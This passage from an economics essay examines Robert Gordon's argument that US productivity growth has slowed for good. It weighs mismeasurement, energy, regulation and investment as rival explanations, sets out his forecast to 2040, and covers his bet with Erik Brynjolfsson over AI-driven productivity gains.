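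Other industries followed similar timetables. Publishers had replaced typesetters with software before web browsers existed. Between about 1985 and 2005, libraries and car dealers' parts departments replaced paper catalogs with electronic ones that also showed whether an item was in stock. Large retailers reorganized their supply chains in the 1980s and 1990s and installed bar-code scanners at the checkout. In 2016 Gordon saw little further change. Offices used their computers much as they had ten or fifteen years before, and people still stocked store shelves.

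The argument depends on the difference between the level of productivity and its growth rate. When a parts department replaces its paper catalogs with computers, each clerk serves more customers, and output per hour rises during the switch. Once every clerk has a screen, productivity stays at the higher level, but the switch no longer adds to growth. To keep growth fast, the industry needs another improvement of similar size. Gordon also cites work by Paul Beaudry and coauthors, who found that demand for skilled mental work in the United States began to fall around 2000. They interpret this as a sign that businesses had finished building their computer systems and needed fewer people for that work.

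Gordon's examples are convincing for offices and shops, but they do not measure how much each change added to productivity. He bases his conclusion that the revolution was over partly on the same weak figures he uses it to explain. He also admits that economists don't know why the gains were concentrated in one decade in the United States but spread out elsewhere. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, notes that the gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine came in several waves, so computers could bring another wave.

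### Free digital goods

Another response is that growth slowed less than the statistics suggest. People spend hours a day on search engines, social networks and online videos that cost them little or nothing, so GDP records little of the benefit. GDP leaves out "consumer surplus", the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay.

To test this, Syverson first calculated how much output would have to be missing. Quarterly growth in output per hour across the whole economy was about 0.32 percentage points lower after 2004. Over the 43 quarters to late 2015, that shortfall compounds to 15 percent of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year. Mismeasurement could explain the entire slowdown only if the average American in 2015 enjoyed $8,400 a year in unrecorded benefits that had not existed in 2004.

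Syverson then updated published estimates of the consumer surplus from home Internet access, which people need for most free digital services. Several came to less than $140 billion. The highest used a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, who treat the time people spend online as part of the price. Syverson valued 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. Adding disposable income gave about $128,400 per person a year. He put the surplus at 3 percent of that, or $3,850, using the top of Goolsbee and Klenow's range. He then counted only people with broadband at home and subtracted the benefits that already existed in 2004, which left $842 billion. That is less than a third of the missing output, even though valuing every leisure hour at the full wage is generous.

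Two further checks support the same conclusion. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries for which Syverson had data, and the slowdown was no larger in countries where more households had broadband. If the industries that make and run digital technology had produced all of the missing output, their real growth from 2004 to 2015 would have been about six times what statisticians recorded.

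Gordon also argues that if measurement error explained the changes in productivity growth, measurement would have had to get worse after 1970, better after 1996 and worse again after 2006, each time by about a percentage point or more. Yet the methods changed only gradually and mostly improved. He also cites David Byrne and coauthors, who corrected the official prices of computers and communications equipment, which had long understated progress. Because the United States made less of this equipment itself after 2004, the correction raises GDP growth less after that year than before it, and the corrected slowdown is 0.3 percentage points larger than the official one.

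Some mismeasurement remains. In a later survey, Syverson found one plausible method that would offset 0.6 points of the slowdown since 2006, a substantial part of it, although Gordon halves that figure to account for Byrne's correction. *Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on five rich countries, attributes 0.21 points of the 1.61-point American slowdown to mismeasurement.

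These studies all cover the renewed slowdown after the mid-2000s, but Gordon's main claim is about the slowdown that began around 1970. Free Internet services cannot explain that earlier slowdown, because it started more than twenty years before the web. Goldin and colleagues report that research on the 1970s attributed less than a third of it to measurement error. If unrecorded benefits were larger before 1970, as Gordon argues, counting them in both eras would widen the gap in growth between the two.

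### Energy, regulation, services and investment

If the slowdown is real, a decline in important inventions may still be only one of its causes, as Nordhaus's "thousand cuts" imply.

Energy fits the 1970s best of the other causes on his list. After the oil shocks, firms ran machines that used a lot of fuel less often or scrapped them early. In a 1982 study that Goldin and colleagues discuss, Michael Bruno attributed most of the 1973–1979 slowdown to the cost of adapting. But oil prices fell sharply in the mid-1980s, and productivity growth did not recover for another decade, so expensive energy may explain how the slowdown began but can't explain why it lasted.

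Regulation is harder to judge, because economists have no good measure of its total burden. As Crafts notes in his objection to the Great Leap Forward, regulation also expanded rapidly in the 1930s and 1940s, when productivity was growing fast. Growth in regulation therefore does not always coincide with slow productivity growth, although the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s may have cost more than the earlier ones.

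The shift to services lowers average productivity growth because it is difficult to teach a class or care for a patient in much less time than before. As more people work in such jobs, the economy's overall rate falls even if no industry slows down. But manufacturing also slowed, with TFP growth dropping from 1.49 percent a year in 1949–1973 to 0.68 percent in 1973–1995 in the figures Field assembles. For the years after 2005, Goldin and colleagues find that changes in the size of industries explain very little of the slowdown except in Germany, and that manufacturing contributed substantially to it in all five countries they study.

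Gordon thinks the slowdown abroad supports his explanation, since a shortage of powerful new inventions would affect every advanced economy. The slowdown abroad makes purely American causes less likely. But Western Europe and East Asia grew fast before 1970 partly because they were rebuilding after the war and adopting technology that Americans already used. Their growth would have slowed as they caught up, even without a shortage of new inventions.

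Weak investment is a more serious rival explanation for the slowdown since 2005. Goldin and colleagues attribute 44 percent of the American slowdown in that period to slower growth of capital per worker, and they think slower growth in trade also contributed. Gordon reports that net investment by American business fell from an average of 3.45 percent of the capital stock in 1950–1986 to 1.50 percent in 2010–2015. He attributes this largely to slow growth, because a firm that expects few new customers has little reason to build another plant. That is reasonable, and a shortage of profitable new technology would also discourage investment. But the 2008 financial crisis reduced investment too, for reasons unrelated to technology, and growth accounting cannot separate the two effects.

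## Why Gordon says the gains cannot repeat, and his forecast to 2040

Gordon concludes from his history that many gains of the special century have reached a ceiling, and that no invention of the coming decades will bring gains as broad. The first conclusion is almost a matter of arithmetic, but the second is a judgment about technology and could be wrong even if the first is right.

In his London lecture, Gordon lists changes that he calls "one-time-only". They include the new comforts of the home, the replacement of horses, the switch from steam engines and belts to electric tools in factories, and the move of a mainly rural population to the cities. Like the fall in infant mortality, these changes cannot happen twice.

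But a ceiling limits progress only on the measures we already have. No one in 1870 could have measured the share of households with a radio, yet by 1940 most had one. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, made a similar point about travel in *The Next Age of Invention*, a City Journal article published before Gordon's book. He compared people who dismiss progress because planes fly no faster to someone in 1890 complaining about the speed of horses. People who can work from home save travel time even if vehicles get no faster.

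### Candidates for the next great invention

Gordon therefore has to argue separately that nothing comparable is coming. He reviews the technologies optimists mention most often, looks only 25 years ahead, and expects gradual rather than revolutionary change.

He notes that American life expectancy fell slightly in 2015, and he expects medicine to keep bodies healthy while more people develop Alzheimer's disease. Robots date back to 1961 and have improved gradually since. 3D printers help designers make prototypes faster but are not suited to mass production. Driverless trucks would save less labor than one might expect, because drivers also unload goods and stock shelves.

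Gordon took a similar view of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016. He thought firms used large data sets mainly for marketing, where one company's gain is another's loss, and he described legal searches, the reading of medical scans, voice recognition and translation as gradual improvements. In 2018 he wrote that robots and AI were replacing workers slowly and only in a minority of industries. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that by 2026 AI systems could complete increasingly long software tasks, and that researchers were using them to study proteins and to speed up work on AI itself. Gordon's list of what AI can do is therefore out of date. But he judges a technology by how much it adds to output across the economy, and AI's new abilities don't by themselves show that.

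Long-range predictions about technology have a poor record. Mokyr recalls that in 1955 *Fortune* magazine published a collection of forecasts for 1980, 25 years ahead, the same span as Gordon's. The mathematician John von Neumann thought energy might be free by then, and the contributors failed to foresee lasers, communication satellites and fiber optics. Gordon could likewise be right about every technology he surveys and still miss an important one that he leaves out.

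A technology can also look minor because it is young. *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2017), a direct answer to Gordon, gives the example of steam power in Britain in 1775, which an observer could have dismissed because its effects were still small. But many inventions that look minor at first stay minor.

In *Two Books for the Price of One*, the economist Daniel Sichel (2016) calls the history extraordinary but the forecast speculative, and he sees plenty of room for optimism. Gordon (2016) replies in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article* that the book is mainly about the past, and he repeats that he expects evolutionary change. Most of the book is about the past, but that does not make the forecast any more certain.

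### What produces inventions

The chance of another cluster of great inventions depends partly on what caused the last one. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson give much of the credit to public institutions. They accept that Gordon describes land grants, agricultural research stations and the patent system but complain that he does not connect them to the pace and kind of American invention. Their own evidence concerns the nineteenth-century post office.

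Gordon replies that these institutions were fairly stable throughout the period, so they cannot explain why electricity and the telephone arrived when they did. He thinks inventors responded spontaneously to technological opportunities. He also thinks the post office gained from new technology rather than causing it, since railroads and cars made parcel post and rural delivery possible.

Gordon's answer is a good one about timing, because stable institutions cannot explain a sudden burst of invention, though inventors may still have needed them to use their opportunities. But the answer also makes his forecast harder to defend. If clusters of inventions appear spontaneously when technical opportunities exist, a period of slow growth is weak evidence about when the next cluster will come.

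Mokyr sees reason to expect more great inventions because science helps inventors, who in turn give scientists better instruments. The barometer led to the discovery of atmospheric pressure, which early steam engines then used. Better microscopes made the germ theory of disease possible. In a short article published by the IMF (2018), Mokyr borrows the historian Derek Price's term "artificial revelation" for what people learn through instruments that detect what their senses cannot. Scientists now have cheap computing, searchable data and machines that can manipulate single molecules. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit, and Mokyr answers that science builds taller ladders. His candidates for the next great inventions include gene editing, AI and materials that scientists design on computers.

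Mokyr's argument has the strength of not depending on any single invention, but it does not show that new discoveries will raise productivity as widely as electricity did. Gordon accepts that innovation continues, but he cites evidence that research workers have become less productive and that drug research brings diminishing returns, so further advances may take more research effort. Mokyr also gives no dates, so both could be right if the gains he expects come after 2040.

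Mokyr also objects to judging the future by TFP because he expects some innovation to go into repairing the damage from earlier inventions, which TFP measures poorly. If a country replaces a fossil-fuel plant that makes electricity for 15 cents a kilowatt-hour with a wind farm that does so for 15.5 cents, measured TFP in power generation falls by about 3 percent, even though the country has stopped some of the harm to the climate. By the same reasoning, growth in the special century looked faster than it was because the figures did not subtract the damage from pollution.

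Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks Gordon may be too optimistic. In *Winter Is Coming*, Clark (2016) points out that manufacturing does most of the research and has historically had faster TFP growth, but makes up a shrinking share of the economy. Services now produce about 80 percent of value added, and many service jobs consist of cooking, serving food and cleaning. Clark imagines that workers from the fourteenth century could do many of these jobs with a little training.

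Clark also calculates that more than 80 percent of corporate research spending is in industries that produce less than 5 percent of value added. If TFP in those industries grew by 4 percent a year, it would add only about 0.2 percentage points to growth in the whole economy. The total benefit can be larger, because an industry's inventions can also raise productivity among its customers, as electric motors did in factories of every kind. Gordon welcomes most of Clark's points as additional reasons for caution, but thinks Clark goes too far in seeing no progress in education since the printing press.

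### From productivity to the typical income

To forecast growth for 2015–2040, Gordon starts with past growth in output per hour and subtracts the headwinds one at a time. He leaves out 1994–2004, when output per hour grew by 2.26 percent a year, because he thinks the digital revolution's main changes to business cannot happen again. In the other 35 years between 1970 and 2015, growth averaged 1.38 percent a year.

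Gordon first subtracts 0.18 points for education, which leaves 1.20 percent. The share of Americans who finish high school has barely changed since 1970. The country has also dropped from first to sixteenth place in college completion, and 40 percent of recent graduates have jobs that do not require a degree. In the London lecture Gordon puts the education headwind at 0.3 points, but there he compares the future with education's contribution to growth in the twentieth century. Mokyr thinks digital technology and AI will improve teaching enough to reverse this headwind.

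Gordon then subtracts 0.4 points because he expects hours of work per person to fall, mostly as the baby-boom generation retires. That leaves growth in output per person at 0.80 percent. The share of adults in the labor force fell from 66.0 percent in 2007 to 62.8 percent in 2015–2017, and Gordon attributes 2.5 points of that 3.2-point fall to aging. Government policy could offset part of this decline. In 2016, 82.2 percent of Canadian women aged 25 to 54 were in the labor force, compared with 74.3 percent of American women. Gordon attributes Canada's higher rate to its tax cuts for two-earner families, support for child care and longer paid parental leave.

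Gordon subtracts another 0.4 points for inequality because the median person's income will grow more slowly than the average if the gains keep going disproportionately to the top. He assumes that inequality will keep rising at about its 1975–2014 pace. In figures he published in 2018, average household income grew faster than the median by 0.47 points a year from 1970 to 2014, but by only 0.26 points from 2000 to 2014. Three other measures, which compare the average for everyone with the average for the bottom 90 percent, give gaps of 0.25 to 0.41 points for the later period. A subtraction of 0.4 is therefore near the top of the recent range.

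Finally, Gordon subtracts 0.1 points for the higher taxes or lower benefits that he expects an aging population and growing public debt to require. The table shows his results in percent a year. The last column shows the results if the starting rate includes 1994–2004.

| Measure | Actual, 1920–2014 | Gordon's forecast, 2015–2040 | Forecast if 1994–2004 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.26 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
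| Output per person | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Median income per person | 1.82 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Median income after taxes and benefits | 1.69 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Including the missing decade raises the starting rate to (35 × 1.38 + 10 × 2.26) ÷ 45, or about 1.58 percent. The median person's disposable income would then rise by about 13 percent over the 25 years, instead of 8 percent. Both figures are far below the 52 percent rise that the 1920–2014 rate would produce.

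Leaving out 1994–2004 is still the most questionable step in the forecast. Offices can give up paper only once, but another technology could bring another decade of fast growth. By excluding the only fast decade since 1970, Gordon assumes that this will not happen before 2040. If output per hour grew by 2.26 percent a year for ten years and by 1.20 percent for the other fifteen, the average would be about 1.6 percent.

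Most of the slowdown Gordon forecasts comes from slower growth in output per hour. He expects median disposable income to grow 1.39 percentage points more slowly than it did in 1920–2014, and output per hour accounts for 1.06 points of that, including the part he attributes to education. The other headwinds add less because some of them also held back incomes in the past. The fall in hours per person subtracts 0.25 points more than it did then, and inequality 0.11 points more, while taxes and benefits subtract slightly less.

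Mokyr objects that growth was fast in the twentieth century despite headwinds that included two world wars and the Great Depression. This objection is less useful against Gordon because he thinks the Depression and the Second World War helped to raise productivity.

### The forecast so far

Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* describes a $400 bet between Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who expects large gains from AI. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Gordon said growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Syverson, writing in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the 2010s average at about 1.5 percent, which makes the target look less ambitious.

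Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Assuming the ten years began at the end of 2019, Gordon can win only if growth averages less than about 1.2 percent a year for the rest of the decade. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which gives no sign of such a slowdown. Syverson finds growth of about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, a period that avoids the worst distortions of the pandemic.

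These rates are good by the standards of the 2010s but ordinary by older ones. Growth in nonfarm business has averaged 2.1 percent since 1947, and it reached nearly 3 percent in the boom of 1995–2004.

Gordon could lose the bet and still be right about 2040, because the official figures cover nonfarm business, while his forecast is for the whole economy, including government. Output per hour in the whole economy grew by just under 1 percent a year from 2006 to 2016, while the Bureau's rate for nonfarm business was 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The periods don't match exactly, but if a gap of about half a point has persisted, recent growth in the whole economy has been about 1.6 percent a year. That is above Gordon's 1.20 percent, though fourteen years of the forecast period remain.

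It is also doubtful that AI caused the faster growth. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use the technology lightly or not at all. Syverson notes that the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, around the time Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates. He also found that industries using more AI increased their contribution to productivity growth more, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. It became much stronger when he left out retail, which improved a lot with little AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers a less hopeful explanation, that firms have been letting go of extra workers they kept during the pandemic,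 which raises productivity only until those workers are gone.

The accuracy of Gordon's forecast depends more on how long the faster growth lasts than on what causes it. If growth stayed near its recent rate until 2040 for reasons unrelated to AI, his numbers would be too low even if he was right about the technology.

Gordon has not changed his mind about AI, telling Marketplace in March 2025 that it is "not going to be a revolution". He called the innovations of the past twenty years minor compared with the change from horses to trucks. He expects AI to raise productivity, but doubts that it can automate a large enough share of tasks to make much difference to the whole economy. Brynjolfsson found gains of up to 34 percent among customer service agents who used a language model. If a gain of that size applied to 5 percent of the economy's work, total output would see a one-time rise of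 about 1.7 percent. If it applied to 30 percent, the rise would be about 10 percent. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has forecast a gain of 15 percent over ten years once businesses have widely adopted generative AI. That would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, more than Gordon's entire forecast for growth in output per hour.

The statistics may be slow to show who is right. In early 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, joked that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", which Fortune (2026) compares to Robert Solow's remark about computers. Optimists explain the delay with the "productivity J-curve". When a company pays employees to reorganize its work around AI, accountants record the cost but do not count the new way of working as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the reorganized company produces more,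 and measured productivity is too high because nobody counted the earlier investment. Syverson and his coauthors found that for other technologies the period of understated productivity could last well beyond a decade. If AI follows the same course, much of its effect may not appear in the official figures until the last years of Gordon's forecast.
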